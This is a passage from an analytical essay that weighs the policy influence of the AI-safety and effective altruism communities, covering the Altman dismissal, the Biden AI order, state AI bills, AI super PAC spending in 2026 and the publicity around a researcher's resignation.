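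Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of the study. They set out to describe one community in detail and don't examine parallel ones in depth, including the people who work on present-day harms. So the study can't show whether AI safety is unusual. AI ethics researchers and macroeconomists also have their own conferences, funders and vocabulary. Ethnography is also a poor way to measure how much a group has changed the world, and this study mostly keeps to what the method does well, which is showing how newcomers pick up a group's assumptions.

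Later work gives weak support to the picture of an inward-looking field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside the universities escaped academia's baggage but may also have lost some of its strengths. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. With a sample this small, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%. Timing also explains part of the result, since a new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations properly, which counts against describing the field as a sect.

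### Maps of the network

Several people have tried to map the whole network, mostly from funding and biography. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, linked three new groups to effective altruism. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. Daniel Colson, founder of the AI Policy Institute, had helped set up effective altruist student groups but had since tried to distance himself from the movement. He had raised money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Eric Gastfriend had co-founded Harvard's effective altruist group and was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself.

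Only one of those three links involves funding. The other two are past memberships, which suggest where the founders got their ideas but don't show that anyone else could tell them what to do. Matsakis is careful about this and writes that the groups belong to the same "broad ideological tradition" but disagree on specifics.

*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the campaign group Bull Moose Project, is much less careful. It adds $5.9 billion that donors have already given to $37.8 billion that they have promised, so about 86% of the total is money that nobody has spent. It puts Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, Hastings and the investor Reid Hoffman into one class of funders, though the main thing they have in common is giving to Democrats. It also lists the Center for AI Safety beside the Tides Foundation, a large supporter of left-wing causes with no particular interest in superhuman AI. By this standard,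 Hastings counts as a member of the network, even though Anthropic's trustees chose him as a director from outside the community.

None of these is a sociological network study, and nobody seems to have published one that maps the field's boards, grants or co-authors with a stated method. The claim in Huxiu's article about a core circle of forty or fifty acquaintances would be a good place to start. Fifty people form 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs. A researcher could fix the list of names in advance and count how many pairs have sat on a board together, written a paper together or given each other money, counting each kind of link separately. Doing the same for 50 senior people in chip design or vaccine research would show whether, say, 200 connected pairs is a lot.

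## Decisions: where the community won and lost

Dahl's test counts how often a group gets its way against strong opponents, so the result depends heavily on who chooses which decisions to count. Critics can cite wins in the Biden White House and on California's 2025 AI law, and defenders can cite losses such as a famous veto and a failed primary campaign.

The decisions below all meet the same conditions, whether the community won or lost. Each was an American decision about advanced AI, settled by a vote, signature or veto between October 2023 and November 2026. People from the AI-safety field took an identifiable side, and opponents with money or votes took the other. These conditions exclude Europe. They also exclude decisions companies never disclosed and laws nobody dared to propose, so they probably miss the power to keep issues off the agenda, which Bachrach and Baratz described.

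In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. This well-known decision fails the conditions, since nobody in the field seems to have asked for it. It is still a useful check because it looks a lot like something the field had wanted for years.

Rationalists in the narrow sense hardly appear in these fights. For example, neither MIRI nor Lightcone sponsored either of the California bills. The wins and losses belong mostly to effective altruists and the wider AI-safety field.

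### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it on 17 November 2023. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss him: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his post as chairman the same day.

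Toner and McCauley had clear ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. McCauley had been a director of a British charity that housed several effective altruist projects and worked part-time for RAND. Sutskever and D'Angelo were not known as effective altruists, though D'Angelo sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana.

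So effective altruists cast two of the four votes, too few to dismiss anybody. Even four votes would not have been enough at the start of the year, when the board had nine members and a majority was five. Three directors then left for unrelated reasons and nobody replaced them, so four votes became a majority.

The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Many people assumed that the quarrel was really about safety and that effective altruists had staged a coup. Emmett Shear, the directors' choice for interim chief executive, was well placed to know. He has a cameo in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and had spoken publicly about the danger of AI. He said he had checked before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI's next board blamed a breakdown in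 trust.

Much more evidence came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Sutskever had been weighing his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever brought her those concerns (Robertson and Lopatto 2026). She described a pattern of behaviour, including problems with "honesty and candor", rather than a single offence. She had learned from screenshots on Twitter that ChatGPT existed.

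Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had similar complaints. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she recalls Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's testimony that Altman had falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Toner had recently published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. The release of GPT-4 in India had also alarmed the directors.

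Altman denied trying to deceive anyone, and the jury did not have to decide whether he had. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI on Musk's claims, which concerned the company's turn towards profit, and that the judge dismissed them.

The testimony is evidence against the theory of an effective altruist coup, because Sutskever and Murati, who supplied most of the complaints, were senior insiders not known to belong to the movement. But safety and honesty were harder to separate than Shear's statement suggests. A board meant to keep an AI company careful depends on its chief executive to tell it what the company is releasing, so a director who worried about AI had an extra reason to mind being misled.

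Critics can also point to Sutskever's 2025 deposition. He recalled that, over the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. This is one participant's memory of a chaotic few days. If it is accurate, some directors were willing to hand the company to the rival with the closest ties to effective altruism, whatever their reasons for dismissing Altman.

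The attempt to remove Altman failed because the board had authority over him but not over the people who made OpenAI valuable. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and those shares would have been nearly worthless if the company collapsed. The directors wouldn't explain their decision in detail, so the staff heard mostly from Altman's side. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the firing.

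Some people signed for reasons other than confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

Altman returned within five days. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned him about his terms for returning. According to California Insider, these included removing the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. A researcher using Mills's method on 16 November, the day before Altman was fired, would have listed Toner and McCauley among the most powerful people in AI.

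### RAND and the Biden order

The Washington Examiner reports that in late October 2023 RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an important White House action expected the following week. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required companies to tell the government when they trained models above a certain size and to share their safety test results.

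VentureBeat, summarising a Politico investigation, describes Matheny and his colleague Jeff Alstott as well-known effective altruists who had worked together in the Biden White House. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

Accounts differ on how much of the order RAND wrote. RAND's spokesperson said RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that Alstott and others supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. All three statements could be true if Alstott's team did the drafting and White House staff then rewrote it.

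The most detailed case for RAND's influence comes from a hostile letter to Matheny from the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). It points out that the order adopted all six recommendations that Alstott had made to Congress on 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed it. The match is impressive, but RAND may already have been working with the White House by then, in which case Alstott could have been recommending ideas he knew were in the draft. The letter is also careless in places. For example, it calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has never been.

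It is also hard to tell how much the community influenced export controls on advanced chips. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny brought Ben Buchanan into the White House from a Georgetown think tank that had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on selling chips to China. He says he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. National-security hawks also wanted these limits.

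The critics count the order as a win for the community, but a president could revoke it alone. Donald Trump did so on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. His administration also rescinded a rule restricting chip exports, although Anthropic had urged it to keep the controls.

### The state bills, draft by draft

A bill can pass after its opponents have removed most of what its authors wanted, so counting laws overstates the authors' power. Comparing early and late drafts better shows who made concessions.

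| Bill | Earlier versions | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Developers certify their compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury; the state can seek fines before any harm occurs | Developers take "reasonable care"; no new agency and no perjury; fines mostly follow actual harm or an imminent threat; yearly outside audits |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | At first only protection for whistleblowers and a public computing cluster; a summer draft added published safety plans, incident reports and audits from 2030 | Keeps all of these except the audits; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
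| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Yearly outside audits in the first draft; a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm; fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million | No audits and no ban; published safety plans; incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, dealt with AI disasters such as attacks on the power grid, and its final text covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Outside sponsors of California bills usually help write them. One sponsor of SB 1047 was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House.

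By August 2024 Wiener had removed the parts of the bill that frightened companies most, partly at Anthropic's suggestion. The legislature passed it easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. The community clearly lost, even though the bill had the support of a broad coalition that included Hinton, Bengio, Musk, the actors' union and more than a hundred Hollywood figures.

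Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The bill had a very direct link to effective altruism, since its sponsors included the Secure AI Project, led by Nick Beckstead, who had run FTX's charitable foundation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while technology trade groups opposed it. Unusually, SB 53 became stronger as it moved through the legislature.

The sponsors can't take all the credit for that. After his veto, Newsom had asked a panel of academics for advice. In its June 2025 report, the panel recommended more openness about safety and a system for reporting incidents, and Wiener added both to his bill. One of the panel's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The law is therefore at least as much a compromise with a former opponent as a victory over her. Companies must publish their safety plans, but no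 Californian official can stop them from releasing a model.

New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, was weakened before it became law. Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes got a fairly strict version through the legislature in June 2025, with the ban on risky releases intact. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, and signed it in December. The maximum fine for a first violation fell by 90%, to $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the size at which the law starts to apply.

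The demand for audits was the next to recover. California and New York had both deleted audit requirements from their laws, and judging by those two laws alone, the field seemed unlikely to win them elsewhere. But in July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

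These cases suggest a fairly consistent limit on what the field could win. By late 2026 it had won rules that make companies disclose information and one law that makes them let auditors in, but no state law that would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, which was the aim of the stricter drafts.

In 2025, before most of the state laws had passed, Republican leaders in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, with strong support from technology companies. Safety groups fought the ban, as did forty state attorneys general, seventeen Republican governors, musicians and children's charities. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The Senate would still have removed the ban even if 48 of those senators had switched sides. The fight was closer than the vote suggests, because a compromise had collapsed only the night before, but it is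 hard to argue that the safety groups decided the result.

### Washington in 2026

The federal government still has no general law on frontier AI. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would share their most advanced models with the government before release. Just Security notes that the order explicitly avoids creating a licensing system. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but didn't publish it, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

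The government had already shown how much force it could use against Anthropic on 12 June, when it ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The only practical way to comply was to switch the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the apparent reason as a narrow "jailbreak", a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said that the trick had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

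The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). They had lasted eighteen days, and neither California nor New York would let its own officials impose such restrictions.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had long wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. But it describes the actual decision as arbitrary, with no agreed tests or thresholds, and says it was hard to tell whether officials feared the model or disliked the company. Anthropic still supported giving the government this power, but wanted Congress to define it in a law with a fair process.

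It would be unreasonable to count this as a victory for the community, since the target was the company with the most extensive links to effective altruism, and the company objected. Yet the outcome resembles what the field wanted, so someone who knew only the field's wishes and the outcome might well have given the field credit.

Three serious proposals to regulate AI were before Congress by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

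- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before it released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.
- The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

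When Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, it would, according to its summary, have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By December the Act had changed, and none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Safety groups had wanted this for years, but Democrats, many of whom had always opposed overriding state laws, had won Congress in the meantime.

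Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Wiener and Bores both had to drop this demand in 2025, but a Republican administration now supports it. None of the three congressional proposals is law, and they will probably change, as the state bills did between drafts.

### The money in the 2026 elections

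Two networks of American super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million together. Public First wants stricter safeguards, and its backers include Anthropic and its employees.

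The community wasn't outspent in this election, though its defenders often describe it that way. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs spent $27.9 million on candidates, while safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million, about 1.6 times as much. Citation Needed's tracker gives a higher total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats and puts Leading the Future's share at $37.6 million, less than half.

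Those comparisons need two qualifications. The industry had far more money than it used. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future launched with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Two Meta committees held another $65 million and had spent nothing by June. The $44.4 million also includes groups outside the AI-safety field. One of them, Guardrails Alliance, gets money from teachers' unions as well as AI employees, and a former Harris campaign official leads another.

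*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network.

The biggest fight was the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, which Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, lost. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge calculates that about two-fifths of the two networks' combined primary spending went toward supporting or opposing Bores.

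By Dahl's test this is a plain defeat, since the safety side named its candidate, outspent the opposition by nearly two to one and lost. It is less clear what the industry gained. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and he rebuffed both camps in his victory speech (Rogelberg, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for the state bills, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single figures until the attacks made him famous. Calvin also said that Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result, and although he is an ally of Bores, he is right about that.

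Both networks' records look better or worse depending on which races one counts. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with a cryptocurrency network that claimed to have backed 86 winners in 93 races. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI network Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the November general election, also mostly in safe seats.

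The network did badly in contested races. It and an allied committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. It also lost House races in Montana and North Carolina. Gage writes that the network lost every competitive race it entered, but it supported Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who won by five points. In that race, Public First spent over three times as much on his Republican opponent.

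All the Democrats that Public First backed won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills and will be in Congress when it debates the federal ones.

The candidates' parties explain these results much better than the source of the money does. Gage and Sataua name thirteen candidates whom one network or the other supported in these races. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose gets twelve right, missing only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Predicting that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose gets eight right, little better than chance. A few of the seats, including Wiener's in San Francisco, were never in doubt.

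The populist groups have the most impressive record, since all ten candidates they targeted lost. Gage warns against reading much into it, because most of the targets were Republicans in a year when the Democrats gained more than forty House seats. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of those gains to anger about data centres, and voters rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. People who object to a data centre are often worried about electricity bills and noise, and they may vote the way Yudkowsky would like without any interest in superintelligence.

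### The record and the attribution problem

The table puts the cases together. The June withdrawal is in the last row because it does not meet the conditions for the others.

| Decision | What the safety side wanted | Main opponents | Result | How much credit or blame it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order, 2023 | Reports on large models and their safety tests | Republicans, parts of the industry | Won, until Trump revoked the order in 2025 | Substantial for section 4, if Politico is right about the drafts |
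| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Two directors with EA ties voted to remove him | Staff, Microsoft, investors | Lost within five days | Shared with Sutskever and D'Angelo, whose votes were essential |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Legal duties to prevent disasters | Large AI companies, investors, Pelosi | Newsom vetoed it | High for the bill's existence |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | No ban | Republican leaders, technology companies | Won, 99 to 1 | Small, since many larger groups opposed the ban |
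| SB 53, 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits | Technology trade groups | Mostly won, without audits | Shared with Newsom's panel |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Audits and a ban on risky releases | Technology companies, investors | Passed in a much weaker form | High for the first draft, low for the final text |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Priority for American buyers of advanced chips | Nvidia | Congress left it out of the final defence law | Shared with national-security hawks |
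| Bores's primary, 2026 | A seat for Bores | Leading the Future, rival candidates | Lost | High, given $15 million of spending |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Independent audits | Opponents of state regulation | Won | Unclear |
| General election, 2026 | Allies in both parties | Leading the Future | Democrats won, Republicans mostly lost | Small beside the national swing |
| Three federal proposals, 2026 | Power to block dangerous models | Opponents of federal regulation | Undecided | Too early to judge |
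| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models, 2026 | Nobody seems to have asked for it | Anthropic objected | The government imposed it, then lifted it | None that anyone has shown |

The field won some of these decisions, lost some and got a weaker version of what it wanted in others. It has some power, since bills it helped write became law against the wishes of some very rich companies, but its record is poor for a ruling elite. Disagreement from a governor, a president or a company's own staff is the most reliable predictor of a loss.

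But a count of wins doesn't measure influence, since voters, unions and other scientists wanted some of the same laws. The field's influence is how much it changed the chance of each result. Suppose that six bills each had a 60% chance of passing with the field's help and a 45% chance without it. On average, 3.6 of them would pass with its help and 2.7 without it, so the field would appear to have won three or four times when its work added about one law. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

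The community's defeats also had later effects. SB 1047 failed, but it led Newsom to appoint the panel whose advice shaped SB 53. Without the failed bill, California might have had no AI safety law in 2025. The dismissal of Altman probably set the field back, because the field lost two directors and the episode made investors wary of boards with the power to remove a chief executive.

Documents could settle some of this. RAND's drafts would show how much of section 4 its staff wrote, and comparing them with the White House's earlier drafts would show how much of that was new. For the state laws, a researcher could check whether similar bills did any worse in states where legislators introduced them without help from safety groups.

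## Public attention, reputation and the terms of the debate

A group that often loses votes can still be powerful if it decides what people vote on. In March 2023, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about an article in which Yudkowsky warned that AI would kill everyone on Earth, and some people in the room laughed. By September 2026, senators from both parties were treating that danger as a serious subject. This looks like agenda-setting power because rationalists had wanted it for about two decades, but wanting the change doesn't show that they caused it.

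### What Coxon said and who replied

Jacob Coxon is a 27-year-old researcher who spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry because both companies were "gambling with our lives".

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and he didn't think private companies should make that choice alone. In an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise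 on safety to outlast its rivals, but he worried about what it would do later, because a company that has to race has to cut corners.

Several better-known people had already said much the same, but far fewer people saw it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's post about his resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew roughly a million views in two days. Coxon's post had nearly 76 million views overnight and over 115 million by the next day (ContentGrip, *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*), about 19 times Leike's total.

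Fortune (2026) wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people. That figure is probably too high, because Twitter counts views, and someone who scrolls past a post twice can add two. A view can also last less than a second.

The replies from colleagues are more informative than the view count. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Employees rarely say such things about their employer in public. But Hubinger had worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, so his agreement doesn't show that the worry had spread beyond the community.

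Ted Cruz's reply is better evidence of that. The Republican senator had written the hostile letter to RAND in 2024, so he had no fondness for effective altruists, but within about two days he called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" development.

Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed with Coxon, but Coxon deserves less credit for that. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had said a week earlier that they would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI.

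None of this committed anyone to much. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen complained that members of Congress routinely say they are concerned about AI and then fail to pass safeguards. The serious federal bills were still proposals in December. Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Ten weeks after the resignation, the company went ahead with its record sale of shares.

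### Coxon's money and his past

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, and employees own none of their shares until they have stayed for six. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Someone trying to get rich by frightening people about AI would have waited two more months to resign, although Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which such fears could also promote. Giving up the Anthropic shares is much weaker evidence that he wasn't seeking esteem, because the resignation made him famous.

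In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who went to work in the industry and timed his departure, and that the press missed this. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who once directed research at MIRI, under its earlier name, and has long disagreed with Yudkowsky.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 Good Ventures gave him a $20,159 scholarship, according to a conservative research group's reading of the foundation's filings. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point", since the records naming recipients no longer seem to be public. He also notes that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, has advised people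 for years to take jobs at AI companies and change them from inside.

If the scholarship is real, Coxon probably worried about AI before he built any. That would contradict the story that he was a programmer who suddenly became alarmed on the job, but it would also weaken the charge of bad faith, since he would have held the view before it could make him famous. Goertzel himself calls Coxon's fear heartfelt. And $20,159 is small compared with a researcher's pay at OpenAI, so it is hard to believe that it bought his loyalty four years later.

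### Who arranged the publicity

In late September, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) reported that the public-relations firm DEY. had been booking Coxon's interviews. The firm represents many prominent AI-safety figures. One source, whom the outlet describes as having direct knowledge, said DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, and that these overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

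Before the report came out, Coxon said that he was not working with any third-party organisations. That was false if the firm was already booking for him, but it may have been true at the time if he hired a publicist later because a hundred reporters were calling. The date of his first contact with DEY. and the name of whoever paid its bill would mostly settle the question.

The Soares bookings would be more revealing, if true. A publicist who booked interviews for Soares in advance because of Coxon must have known that Coxon was about to resign. But the claim rests on a single anonymous source, and Soares had a book to promote and gave interviews all the time, so the overlap could also be luck. There is firmer evidence that Coxon himself planned ahead. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive on his resignation the day he posted, so somebody must have told the paper beforehand. Coxon could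 have done that without help from a movement.

The newsletter Obsolete makes a good argument against the larger suspicion that a campaign manufactured all of the attention. If a campaign could buy that many views so quickly, it argues, AI companies would have used one to make themselves popular. The industry has tried to do this. Tom's Hardware describes a news site, linked to the $125 million super PAC Leading the Future, that emailed real people under the name of a reporter who didn't seem to exist. Twitter users had shared the site's articles only four times, and roughly half of the engagement came from the president of one PR firm.

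This answer rules out the idea that somebody bought the attention, but not that somebody helped to launch the post. Wang's (2026) investigation for a Stanford student newspaper, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists, working through political committees, charities and research groups, to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Much of that effort is public, since the groups ask for a slowdown under their own names, and advocates of any cause plan ahead. It would be worse if people had hidden who was paying whom or had written Coxon's words for him, though nobody has produced evidence that anyone else wrote them.

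### The administration's attacks

In its mid-September post against effective altruism, the Department of War also promised that the United States would "continue to be AI DOMINANT!" Forlini cites two other attacks alongside it. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused effective altruists of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm" the armed forces into submission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called their ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

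Hegseth's remark seems to date from February 2026, when the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over how the armed forces could use its models. So the hostility began before Coxon's post, though the post and the warnings that followed gave officials a reason to return to it. The February dispute was with a company that had contracts and lawyers, and "effective altruism" was a derogatory term for its scruples.

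The Pentagon's naming of effective altruism as an enemy is good evidence of the movement's reputation. Floyd Hunter, who studied power in Atlanta by reputation, would have counted it as evidence of power. But these officials want little regulation and are trying to discredit people who want more. Forlini reads the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it turns into law. For that purpose, a small, odd, mostly left-leaning movement makes a better opponent than the 63% of Americans who share some of its fears. Officials would plausibly attack effective altruism whether it was strong and in their way or weak and easy to mock.

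Some groups in history have been thought far more powerful than they were. The Bavarian government banned the Illuminati, a secret society of Enlightenment enthusiasts, in 1785, and the society soon collapsed. Its reputation was greatest after it had no members left, when two widely read books published in 1797 blamed it for the French Revolution.

Reputation can turn into power when people defer to it, as the people of Gary did with US Steel, but the Pentagon did not defer. The effective altruism label may even be driving powerful people away. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Dario Amodei was a key figure in the movement's early days but now denies any link to it. If he means it, the movement has lost its most powerful friend. Otherwise, he has decided that being associated with it would do him more harm than good.

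### What the polls showed

After the attacks began, a *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini takes this as a sign that the campaign failed and that feeling against AI grew.

A single poll can't show that concern has grown, and older polls make this result less surprising. In May 2023 Reuters and Ipsos found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. The questions differ, so the two-point gap isn't evidence of a change in opinion, but they are similar enough to suggest that most Americans may have held some version of this view for three years. If so, Coxon had more effect on how much people talked about the danger than on how many believed in it. A better test would ask the same people the same question before and after 8 September.

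The polls show that officials failed to make the worry disreputable, but not that anyone will vote on it, and the November results followed party lines.

### Books, films and a house full of influencers

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. A nonfiction book can get there with several thousand sales in a week, far fewer than 115 million views. But someone who reads a whole book spends hours with its argument, and some of this book's readers write laws or newspaper columns.

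A few readers are known by name, including Vice President Vance, who said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, the forecast by a mostly rationalist team. Sixteen months later, his administration was denouncing effective altruists on social media. Reaching such a senior reader is an achievement, but it evidently didn't decide what the administration did next.

Yudkowsky has also met Senator Sanders to discuss AI. The meeting may have influenced Sanders's bill, because a ban on superintelligence is much closer to what Yudkowsky wants than to Sanders's usual complaints about billionaires. But Sanders had his own reasons to distrust the industry, and in December 2025 he was already calling for a halt to new data centres. Early drafts of the bill would show whether his office added superintelligence after he talked to Yudkowsky.

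The most prominent film is *The AI Doc* (2026), in which the director Daniel Roher interviews people who fear AI and people who want it developed faster. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a persistent critic of the AI-safety movement, collected reviews that found it too gentle with both groups. One reviewer called it "toothless", and another thought the first half resembled a long advertisement for the technology. Her selection of bad reviews is a poor sample, but if these reviewers are right, the film gave the community and its opponents the same platform.

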